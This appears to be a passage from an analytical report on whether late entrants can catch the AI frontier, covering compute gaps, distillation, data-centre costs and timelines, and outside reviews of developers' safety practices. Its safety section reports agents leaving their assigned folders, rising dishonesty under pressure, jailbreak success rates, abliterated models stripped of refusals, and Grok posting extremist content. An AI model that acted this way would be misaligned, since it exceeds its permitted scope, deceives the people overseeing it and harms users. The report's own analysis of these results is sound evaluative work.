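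|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3 | 45 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | About 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | About 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after a little more than three years and then closes, even though the leader's spending advantage keeps growing. With an older estimate of how loss depends on compute, the gap peaks after about ten years.

The same equation suggests that a rich developer gains little by outspending a rich rival. Tripling effective compute from 10²⁰ FLOP cuts the loss by 0.13, but tripling it from 10²⁶ cuts it by only 0.016. A newcomer's model would therefore predict text about as well as the leader's, even if the newcomer had somewhat more or fewer chips.

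The data give this argument mixed support. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared models by the price of using them and found that cheap models had moved much closer to the best ones. To compare developers' ability to train models, they had to use parameter count as a rough substitute for training compute. By that measure the gap was constant or growing, and they called the result inconclusive. They were also unsure whether their equation applies to reinforcement learning, in which models can learn skills that human text does not contain.

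### Success rates and time horizons

Whether developers with small budgets catch up depends on the measure used. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), including all three researchers who made the meek-models argument, proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On many measures without a maximum, the gap persists or grows. They call the two kinds "meek" and "mighty".

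One model can look very different on each. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model with a 1% chance of error per step completes a ten-step task 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Its time horizon, here the number of steps it can complete half the time, is about 69. The table compares a leader and a follower as both improve:

| | Error per step | Success on ten-step tasks | Horizon in steps |
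|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, early | 2% | 82% | 34 |
| Leader, early | 1% | 90% | 69 |
| Follower, later | 0.2% | 98% | 346 |
| Leader, later | 0.05% | 99.5% | 1,386 |

The follower has almost caught up on ten-step tasks, but its task horizon has gone from half as long as the leader's to a quarter as long. A company that wants an assistant for short tasks would hardly notice the difference, but one that wants to automate a month-long research project would.

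The ECI behaves like the horizons, because scores on it rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. The gap in points between two developers therefore stays constant if the ratio of their compute does, and grows if that ratio grows. A late entrant that buys chips as fast as the leader need not fall further behind on either kind of measure, but one with a fixed budget would keep falling further behind on the ECI even as its exam scores converged with the leader's.

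The measure that matters to a careful leader depends on the danger. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through making a weapon, a compute lead only delays others from reaching that threshold. If the danger comes from one party having a stronger model than everyone else, as in a contest between attackers and defenders, the lead may keep its value. Fogelson and colleagues stress that their results concern the long run. Gaps that eventually close usually widen first, and plans that depend on a leader's head start cover months rather than decades.

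### Reinforcement learning and the role of talent

These studies cover almost none of the frontier models of 2026. Mertens and colleagues ended their sample in March 2025 and left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they lacked data on the compute such models use while answering. When they included those ten, compute was still the largest influence at the frontier, but by a smaller margin.

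OpenAI's next major release, GPT-5, broke with the older pattern by beating GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks after a smaller final training run, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New reinforcement learning methods had let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. Most of the leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, which is hard to reconcile with a 5,000-fold increase at the frontier.

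While a new method like this still takes little compute, a follower with few chips can do well, as DeepSeek did with R1. The opportunity may not last. Epoch AI noted that developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon rival pre-training compute, and expected total training compute to rise again. xAI had already used half of Grok 4's training compute for post-training. Abundant hardware probably matters more now than it did when R1 came out, but no one has tested this with a regression on the newer models.

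Talent is harder to account for. Mertens and colleagues' developer effects remove only advantages in skill that stay the same throughout the period. If a company hires better researchers while it buys more chips, the estimated effect of compute includes some of the researchers' contribution.

Developers also normally test a design in small experiments and give it a large training run only if it looks promising, and they may never release a large model that disappoints. Most models in the data are therefore ones their developers had reason to expect would use compute well. A newcomer that puts ten times more compute into an untested design should expect a smaller improvement than the regression predicts.

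## What an entrant must build, buy or copy

To build a good model, a late entrant needs far more money than the final training run costs. Developers use most of their research compute to find out what to train, and they need people to choose the experiments, write the software and collect the data. A late entrant can get some of this more cheaply than the leaders did by copying their methods, hiring their staff or training on their models' outputs.

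### What followers spend on research

A follower that can skip experiments should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated this share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Only MiniMax seems to fit, but about 40% of what it spent on final runs went to one product, the video generator Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. That figure is slightly too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

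Z.ai's share is probably too high because it covers only rented compute, and the company also owns some equipment.

The amounts of money differ much more than the shares:

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | $27 million | $189 million |
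| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | $109 million |

Z.ai spent about a twenty-fourth as much as OpenAI on experiments and other research. A follower that saves the same proportion on experiments and final runs splits its spending between them just as a leader does, so the split can't be used to measure how much copying saves. The small totals don't prove that copying replaced experiments either, because neither company could have afforded OpenAI's research budget and both had models behind the frontier.

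### Copying methods

A newcomer can learn a lot from public information. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew only the outline of its design, but within seven months had built a system that scored about 80% on a standard test, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several companies produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing o1, and Epoch AI relays a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within two weeks.

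Second Thoughts notes that the leading American companies now rarely publish their methods. But a newcomer with large clusters could use a published Chinese method with far more compute than its developers had.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, because the leaders copy too. They read the same papers and hire researchers from smaller companies. If a newcomer invents a better method but needs a year or two to assemble enough chips to exploit it, the leaders can probably work out the method and apply it first.

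### Hiring staff and buying companies

Hiring is the quickest way to get knowledge that nobody has published, but the leaders are hard to outbid. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Mark Zuckerberg recruited top AI researchers for his new laboratory in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), he offered them enormous pay packages, delivered soup to them by hand and promised "industry-leading levels of compute". The promise of compute probably mattered because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Abundant compute therefore helps a newcomer hire, but xAI's loss of its co-founders shows that it doesn't guarantee that people stay.

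Buying a company brings a working team at once, and often data that the buyer could not collect quickly. Meta's investment in Scale AI and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor both came within a year of a much better model. But few such companies exist, and a leader can bid for them too.

### Distillation

In the strict version of distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a stronger teacher model assigns to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, which contains less information.

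*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) used the strict version of distillation to train three small models from a larger teacher model, at between a tenth and a half of the cost of training comparable models from scratch. But training the teacher took more than ten times as much compute as training all three small models combined, so distillation is cheap only for a developer that doesn't have to pay for the teacher.

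How well a skill transfers depends on the skill and on the size of the student. DeepSeek distilled R1 into models of several sizes, with these results:

| Model | Parameters in use (billions) | Mathematics problems (MATH) | Graduate science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 | 83.9% | 33.8% |

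Distillation can appear to save more than 90% of the compute when only mathematics is considered. Epoch AI found weaker evidence for distilled models that kept a broad range of abilities, which it interpreted as a several-fold gain in efficiency. One example was Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size while training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold gain in that case.

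American companies and officials believe that Chinese developers have used distillation on a huge scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and concludes that it significantly speeds up development.

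Distillation probably doesn't fully explain their progress. Epoch AI points out that broad reasoning ability usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build the software and tasks for it. Distillation also provides no examples beyond the level of the model being copied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore concludes that distillation can spread advanced capabilities but can't directly advance the frontier.

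The leaders are also getting better at blocking distillation. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that DeepSeek needed about 4 billion to distil R1. A campaign of MiniMax's size would still collect more than DeepSeek used after a 90% cut (10 billion tokens), but not after a 99% cut (1 billion).

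No company can block distillation from a model whose weights are public. A newcomer can download the best open-weight model and use the strict version of distillation on it, but that model will be some months behind the frontier.

### A newcomer with as much compute as the leaders

Epoch AI guessed that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, and that other shortcuts add little. That guess was about developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic did in 2025. A newcomer with as many chips as the leaders wouldn't have this compute gap to close.

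Suppose distillation multiplies a developer's effective compute by four. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would reach 40% of the leader's effective compute. A newcomer with the same compute as the leader but methods only a quarter as efficient would match the leader. Shortcuts such as distillation supply the knowledge the newcomer lacks. Once it has caught up, it also has the compute for the experiments and reinforcement learning needed to go further.

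This assumes the newcomer can absorb what it copies. Meta had the chips and could read the same papers as everyone else, but Llama 4 still trailed the leading models when it was released.

### The cost of matching the leaders

The leaders' compute is growing so fast that a newcomer has to aim well above their current level. OpenAI's data centres had 0.6 gigawatts of power at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

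Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion to build, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Estimates for newer equipment are slightly higher. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* takes its figure from the manufacturer Foxconn, and The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive has said up to $50 billion.

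At $44 billion per gigawatt, building as much capacity as either company would cost $220 billion to $265 billion. A newcomer with no customers could match just the half of capacity that a company like OpenAI uses for research, at about half the cost.

An entrant would not need all the money at the start. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year with construction costs spread over the equipment's life, or about $13 billion if the chips last only three years. Lenders have also been willing to provide money upfront. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind a project that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

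But most of those lenders had promises from Broadcom or Google to cover part of their losses if the payments stopped. Only $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion lent for chips had no such promise, and it carried 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the largest protected portion. A newcomer with no revenue would need a similar backer or a parent company as rich as Meta.

### Construction, power and chips

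Large AI data centres take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 is at the fast end, with a reported target of twelve months to reach a gigawatt (Quartz, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of 280,000 H100s seven months after xAI bought the warehouse and 560,000 after thirteen. Meta's Hyperion, begun around the end of 2024, probably won't have chips running until January 2028, though it will then be far larger.

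The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a newcomer that takes fourteen months to build a copy of today's largest site will open with a quarter of the capacity of the site that is largest by then.

No leading AI company depends on one site. The largest site in November 2026, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1 gigawatt of power capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Anthropic's debt-financed project spreads 1.4 gigawatts over five other sites so that several developers can build at once. A rich newcomer could also spread its capacity over several sites, but it would need sites that already have power connections and permits.

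Such sites are scarce. The head of a cloud company said in April that "the power that's available through 2026 is already all spoken for", according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor's newsletter, claims that a grid connection now takes four to seven years in many of the main AI markets, up from two or three in 2024.

Money can shorten the wait. The same newsletter describes a data centre developer that paid $55 million to bring a project forward by four months, a tiny sum beside the cost of a gigawatt site. xAI avoided most of the wait at its first Memphis site, where it began 122 days of work with a grid connection of only 8 megawatts. Gas turbines supplied the rest of the power, but they led to smog, noise and a lawsuit, as Latitude Media (2025) reported. A developer that cares little about such problems can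 therefore get its chips running sooner.

The chips also arrive gradually. Anthropic's lenders expect to pay for its gigawatt of Google chips in about sixteen stages over a little more than a year. If every customer wants more chips at once, suppliers need new production capacity. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Memory is also in short supply. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's production of standard memory chips in 2026.

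Renting is faster, because a newcomer with enough money could outbid some of the companies already using AI chips. The five largest frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest runs smaller language models, advertising systems, video generators and other applications. Rental prices had already risen by about 30% by May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause.

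American export controls leave a Chinese newcomer with fewer options. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Better models that only the leaders can use

A follower must be able to query a model to distil it. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Claude Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February 2026, the public waited 114 days for Claude Fable 5. That wait delayed almost everyone outside Anthropic who wanted to learn from its best model. A leader that kept its best models private for longer would slow distillers more, but would give up the sales that pay for its chips.

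A lab's private models can also speed up its own research. Second Thoughts describes Google engineers who reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them switch from Claude to Google's own tools, which suggests how much researchers already valued a good coding model. A newcomer can buy access to the same public model, but not to the stronger one that the leader's own engineers use.

Suppose two developers would each improve by 14 ECI points a year without AI help, but the leader's private model makes its research 50% faster and the public model makes the newcomer's 25% faster. The leader then gains 21 points a year and the newcomer 17.5, so the gap grows by 3.5 points a year even if they have the same number of chips. If the leader released its best model immediately, this advantage would disappear.

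The size of the real effect is uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI described such gains as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The best public model's ECI score has since risen by about 15 points, so the effect is probably larger now. A developer with more chips can also run more copies of its model on research, but a newcomer with abundant hardware and a mediocre model gets only part of the benefit.

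### A timeline for an entrant with unlimited money

The hypothetical entrant in the table starts from nothing in January 2027 and can pay any price. In the fast version it rents chips equivalent to a million H100s from several cloud companies, and in the slow version it waits for its own data centre. It does no safety testing before release in either version. The table gives times in months from the start.

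| Step | Fast version | Slow version | Can it run in parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a core team or buy a company | 0–2 | 0–9 | Yes, while obtaining compute |
| Obtain compute | 0–3 (rent) | 0–24 (build) | Yes, while hiring |
| Write training software and collect data | 2–7 | 9–17 | Yes, during construction or experiments |
| Run large experiments | 3–7 | 24–30 | Only with software and data work |
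| Pre-train the model | 7–10 | 30–36 (the first run fails) | No |
| Post-train the model | 10–12 | 36–40 | Only the preparation |

All the durations are assumptions, some better supported than others. The two months for hiring is the time between Meta's Scale AI deal and the start of its overhaul. The three months for renting is roughly how long the cloud company CoreWeave once took to install new chips, and it assumes that the entrant finds sellers immediately. The two years for construction is based on Epoch AI's observation that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. SpaceX took up to eight months to rewrite its training programs, and Epoch AI suggests three months for a training run. The times for experiments and post-training are guesses.

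The steps would take 19 months in the fast version and 57 in the slow one if done one after another, or 12 and 40 if overlapped. In the slow version, hiring and software add nothing to the total because the organisation is waiting for its building anyway. A site that took 3.6 years would add another 19 months to that total.

The fast version needs one large site for the final training run, because it is hard to make distant chips work as a single machine. A site with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, about the size of the one Anthropic rented from SpaceX, could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months at a quarter of its peak speed. That is slightly more than the estimated training compute for Grok 4. It may be too little for a frontier model by late 2027, even with better methods.

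Meta's restart is a rough check on these estimates. The fast version still takes twelve months for an entrant with chips but no team, because the software and data work can't start until the team is in place. Meta took ten months from the Scale AI deal. An entrant that already had both chips and a team would skip the two months of hiring and finish in ten months, and Meta took eight from the start of its overhaul. Meta was two months faster by either measure, perhaps because it could reuse some of its existing software and data. xAI, which had to build its first large cluster, took 24 months from its founding to Grok 4, which falls between the two versions.

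An entrant can finish a model and still be behind the frontier. The fast entrant has to settle most of its design in month 7, using what it can learn from models already public. If it copies them perfectly and adds nothing, it will be about five months behind when it releases its model in month 12. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark were both between four and five months behind at release.

Skipping safety tests could save a noticeable part of the total time. If testing took up the whole 114-day delay before Claude Fable 5's release, a newcomer that tested for as long would need almost 16 months instead of 12. The 114 days are probably an upper limit on testing time, since companies also use the period before a release to prepare products and find enough chips to serve customers. In the slow version, the same tests would add less than a tenth to the total time.

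### How many organisations could enter in 2027?

Here, an organisation "enters" if it starts or restarts serious work in January 2027 and, by the end of that year, releases a model no more than six months behind the frontier. Under the slow assumptions, no organisation could enter, even one that already had chips and staff, because the experiments and training alone take sixteen months.

Amazon and Microsoft are the strongest candidates under the fast assumptions. Latitude Media reported that Amazon added 3.8 gigawatts of data centre capacity in about a year and Microsoft 2 gigawatts. Both have AI laboratories, although Epoch AI judges them much less advanced than Google's and Meta's in *AI Chip Owners*. But other developers use much of this hardware. Anthropic uses all of Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, so Amazon would have to displace an important customer or find chips elsewhere.

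A new company or a government could enter only if it rented a very large cluster within weeks, hired an experienced team almost immediately and succeeded at its first large training run. The Emirati company G42 owns a site that should have the equivalent of 250,000 H100s by December 2026, but built it for OpenAI.

The fast assumptions therefore allow two established companies and perhaps one newcomer, but none or one is more likely. Of the ten attempts compared earlier, only Meta's restart came near the frontier within a year, and the quickest new companies took 15 to 17 months while the frontier was barely moving. Developers that began before 2027 could add to the total. Thinking Machines, for example, already has a team and working models, and might need only more compute.

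## What outside reviews show about entrants' safety practices

The case that newcomers are careless depends heavily on the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index grades nine companies about twice a year, and its latest edition gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The grades are a good guide to what companies disclose but a poorer one to how their models behave, and they can't show whether carelessness helped any company develop its models faster.

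### How the index works

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (tests for dangerous capabilities), current harms (incidents and scores on safety benchmarks), safety frameworks (a company's published policies on which dangers it tests for and what it will do about them), existential safety (plans for keeping control of far more capable systems), governance (including protection for whistleblowers), and information sharing.

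The Summer 2026 edition draws on company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of 35 questions, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts, most of them academics, graded each company in the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score, on a scale where a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0.

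### The grades and what changed

The table compares these results with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025). The last column repeats each developer's lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the earlier comparison, where available.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Rank | Lag on 1 September 2026 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | 1st, unchanged | 0 |
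| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | 2nd, unchanged | 2.8 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | 3rd, unchanged | 5.9 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | 6th to 4th | 6.8 |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | 5th, unchanged | – |
| Alibaba | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | 8th to 6th | 5.9 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | 4th to 7th | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | 7th to 8th | 6.8 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | 9th | 20.5 |

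Small differences can change a letter grade or a rank. A 0.03-point difference moved OpenAI from a C+ to a C, though one passage of the 2026 edition still lists a C+. In Winter 2025, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, so xAI's fourth place meant little. However, xAI's score fell by more than two-fifths and DeepSeek's by more than half.

The domain grades show where xAI and Meta moved:

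| Domain | xAI, Winter to Summer | Meta, Winter to Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D to D− | D to D+ |
| Current harms | F to F | D+ to D− |
| Safety frameworks | D+ to D | D+ to C− |
| Existential safety | F to F | F to F |
| Governance | D to F | D to D+ |
| Information sharing | C to D | D− to D+ |

xAI lost most of its ground in governance and information sharing. It had answered the institute's survey in 2025 but did not in 2026, while Meta did the reverse. Answering the survey is itself an indicator, and the answers can supply evidence for others, so some of the change probably reflects which company was willing to talk. But the reviewers also had more serious complaints about xAI. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking the results of its safety tests to decisions about releasing a model.

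### What the grades leave out

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it. It also can't check most of what companies claim. This probably lowers Chinese developers' marks the most. Chinese rules already require some security assessments before deployment, which may give companies less reason to publish voluntary frameworks. The institute explained those rules to its reviewers, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba still got low marks for having no framework of their own.

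The grades also depend on reviewers' judgement, and the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. Some indicators reflect the institute's own politics. For example, a company gets credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A reader who rejects that position has reason to discount the grade a little, but one indicator out of 37 can't explain the two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI.

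The biggest omission is behaviour. Only four of the 37 indicators are scores on safety benchmarks.

### How the models behave

Tests of the models themselves often rank companies differently than reviews of their practices do. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) put AI agents through simulated tasks and measured how often they behaved unsafely. Anthropic's Claude models did best. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came next, although Z.ai has an F for risk assessment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the worst, and Llama 3.3 70B, which is much older than Meta's Muse models, came last.

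*AcademiClaw* (2026) tested whether six models stayed inside their assigned folder while doing tasks set by students. The two Claude models scored about 84 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 71. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (32) and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (34) did about equally badly, although Google had a much better grade than Alibaba.

The index doesn't cover Moonshot, but *DeepSight* (2026) ranked the company's Kimi K2 Thinking first of 14 models for safety across nine kinds of severe risk, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.2 (74.9% against 73.1%). Models with good overall scores still had critical weaknesses on particular risks. If Moonshot trained its models on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, they may have acquired some of Claude's caution along with its skills.

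Grok's results vary by version. In one group of nine tests, *aiXamine* (2026) gave Grok 4 an average of 97.0 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5 (95.6) and Gemini 3 (93.2). Grok 4.1 averaged 88.0, mostly because it scored below 67 on two of the tests.

So the index and these tests both place Anthropic near the top, but their results have little else in common. This is partly because easy tests hide differences between models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that most leading models behaved well in ordinary use, but some failed badly when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

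Good behaviour also offers less protection in an open-weight model, because users can retrain it. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, reported almost no safeguards in "abliterated" models, which people have altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Anyone who did this to Kimi K3 would have a fairly capable hacking tool. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in British and American government tests, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The leading American models completed 28.5, but CAISI explains that their safeguards were switched off for the tests, which ordinary users can't do.

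A low grade is therefore weak evidence that a company's current model is dangerous. Safety practices matter more for the next model, because a company without a testing programme may not discover a dangerous new ability until after release.

### xAI's record

Grok has failed in public several times. In July 2025, shortly before Grok 4 came out, Grok 3 posted antisemitic statements on X and praised Adolf Hitler. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI said a code update had made the model rely too heavily on extremist posts. The company deleted Grok's offensive posts and apologised. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the Grok app, website and X account and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" in January, citing poor age checks and failing content moderation. The index's reviewers pointed to reports that people had used Grok to generate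 sexual images of children on a large scale and to make fake nude pictures of real people. They also criticised the leaders over families' lawsuits against OpenAI and Google for suicides and self-harm, but gave both a C for current harms.

xAI's paperwork has often come late. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the company had skipped a document that is standard in the industry. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the model. It judged the overall risk to be low, though xAI had not tested the model's radiological or nuclear knowledge.

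xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), the February version of its safety framework, left its limits on dangerous knowledge to be filled in later. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) supplied numbers in August, but they were not demanding. One rule allowed xAI to release a model if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch objected that this test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

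The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June, after the index's cut-off date. It makes safety evaluations a condition of public release, which addresses one of the reviewers' complaints, at least on paper. However, its passages on deciding whether a risk is acceptable contain no numbers, which makes it hard to check the claim in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) that the model falls below the framework's thresholds for dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry. With its safeguards off, Grok 4.6 scored 67% on a test of practical virology, compared with 22% for the average expert, according to xAI's 2025 draft.

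Grok 4.6 has a model card dated 12 August, the day the model was released, and SpaceX revised the card five days later. Forkast's report that the model came without one was therefore either wrong or soon out of date. Park (2026) made the same complaint about the previous model in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, but that model now has a card too, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*.

Most of the safety results in Grok 4.6's card come from SpaceX's own tests, and they are mixed. Standard jailbreaks worked 0.04% of the time, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but the success rate of another set of jailbreaks rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Dishonesty under pressure also rose, from 0.67% to 1.90%. The card reports that the model never complied with requests involving child sexual abuse material, but this is limited reassurance because Grok 4.6 produces only text and the scandal was about images. SpaceX also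 launched the model for programmers and office workers, and had not yet put it into the Grok app or X, where the earlier failures happened.

LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* is the best outside evidence of improvement. LatchBio tested whether models would refuse disguised dangerous biology tasks while still helping with routine research. Grok 4.6 was the only model to score above 50% on both, though it could still have helped with many of the disguised tasks. LatchBio also found that the version in service at the time did significantly better than earlier versions of Grok 4.6, so SpaceX apparently improved the safeguards after release.

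SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced an "entirely new safeguard stack" in September. The company reported a leading score of 62.4% on LatchBio's test. It also said that Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky requests on HackerBench, its own cybersecurity test. Grok 4.6 let through 6.9% on an earlier version of that test, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. xAI's F predates these changes.

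### Do weak practices save time?

A careless developer can save time by skipping work just before release. Grok 4 gives a rough upper limit of six weeks for the time saved on documents. If xAI had held the model until its model card was ready, Grok 4 would have come out after OpenAI's GPT-5 and three points behind, with a lag of 18 weeks instead of 12. This is an upper limit because xAI could have written the card while finishing the model.

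Testing the model properly can take longer, but it delays release more than it delays research. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview months before the public got its successor, Claude Fable 5. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad internal use. Engineers at both companies could therefore use the new models during testing.

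A newcomer could speed up the research itself by moving chips from safety work to capabilities. Developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on safety, so the shares in this table are invented. It compares a careful developer with a rival that has the same hardware and spends nothing on safety. The conversion to time uses the estimate by Ho and colleagues that ten times as much compute is worth about eight months of progress:

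head start in months = 8 × log₁₀(1 ÷ (1 − share spent on safety)).

| Share of compute the careful developer spends on safety | Rival's compute for capabilities, relative to the careful developer's | Rival's head start |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 5 days |
| 10% | 1.11 times | 11 days |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 24 days |
| 50% | 2 times | 73 days |

The rival might also discover better methods sooner. If discoveries rise in proportion to compute, a rival of the developer in the 10% row would improve its methods 11% faster. By the same study's estimate, methods account for a little over half of the frontier's progress, so the rival would gain about three more weeks each year. That figure is probably too high, because doubling the number of experiments rarely doubles the number of useful discoveries. The same reasoning applies to staff, if safety researchers would be equally good at making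 models more capable. Only a developer spending a very large share of its resources on safety would give a careless rival a head start of several months.

There is little sign that safeguards slow a developer by making its models worse. *AcademiClaw* found almost no relationship between how safely a model behaved on a task and how well it did the task, and concluded that safety does not measurably reduce performance. LatchBio found that Grok 4.6's refusals did not hurt its scores on other biology tests. Neither result shows how much work the safeguards took to build.

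Comparisons between companies also suggest that carelessness isn't a large advantage. If it were, the companies with the worst safety grades should be closer to the frontier than their resources would suggest. Among the eight companies with a measured lag, those with better grades are generally closer to the frontier, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. This doesn't prove that safety work helps, because leaders have more money to spend on it and face more scrutiny. Anthropic and Meta are a slightly fairer comparison because they had similar amounts of hardware, by Epoch AI's estimates. Anthropic had both the better safety grade and the stronger models.

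Better safety practices clearly didn't prevent SpaceX's or Meta's comeback. SpaceX released three models in eleven weeks during the same summer that it rewrote its framework and strengthened its safeguards, and Meta's grade rose while its new laboratory was catching up. The practices may still have slowed both companies somewhat, because their new data, new staff and large amounts of money could have offset the effect.

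### Why newcomers get low grades

Company age doesn't seem to be the main reason for the poor grades. Young organisations may have fewer formal procedures of every kind, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all founded in 2023, each got an F. xAI did not publish even a draft framework until it was 19 months old. But Meta and Alibaba, which are large and established, also got poor grades. If age were the main problem, scores should rise as companies mature, but those of xAI and DeepSeek fell sharply between the two editions.

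Entrants may also add safeguards once customers demand them. This fits xAI fairly well. It published Grok 4's model card six weeks late and Grok 4.6's within days at most. By then it was selling Grok 4.6 to businesses through Cursor and add-ins for Microsoft Office. The engineer Addy Osmani wrote that if SpaceX published its safeguards and governance, the reasons to use Grok would "get a lot stronger". Approaching legal deadlines may have had a similar effect.

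If this explanation is right, the most dangerous period comes early, because a newcomer would reach the frontier first and add safeguards afterwards, as xAI did with Grok 4. A careful leader considering a pause could not count on those safeguards, since the pause might fall in the first months, before they were in place.

Mistral shows that weak safety practices alone do not get a company to the frontier quickly. It has the lowest score in the index and no published safety framework, and its leadership plays down the risks of frontier AI. Yet its measured lag is by far the longest among the graded companies. xAI's Grok 4.6 came much closer to the frontier, so xAI is the greater threat to a careful leader's plans, even though its safety score is twice Mistral's.

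## Formal models of a race with a fast follower

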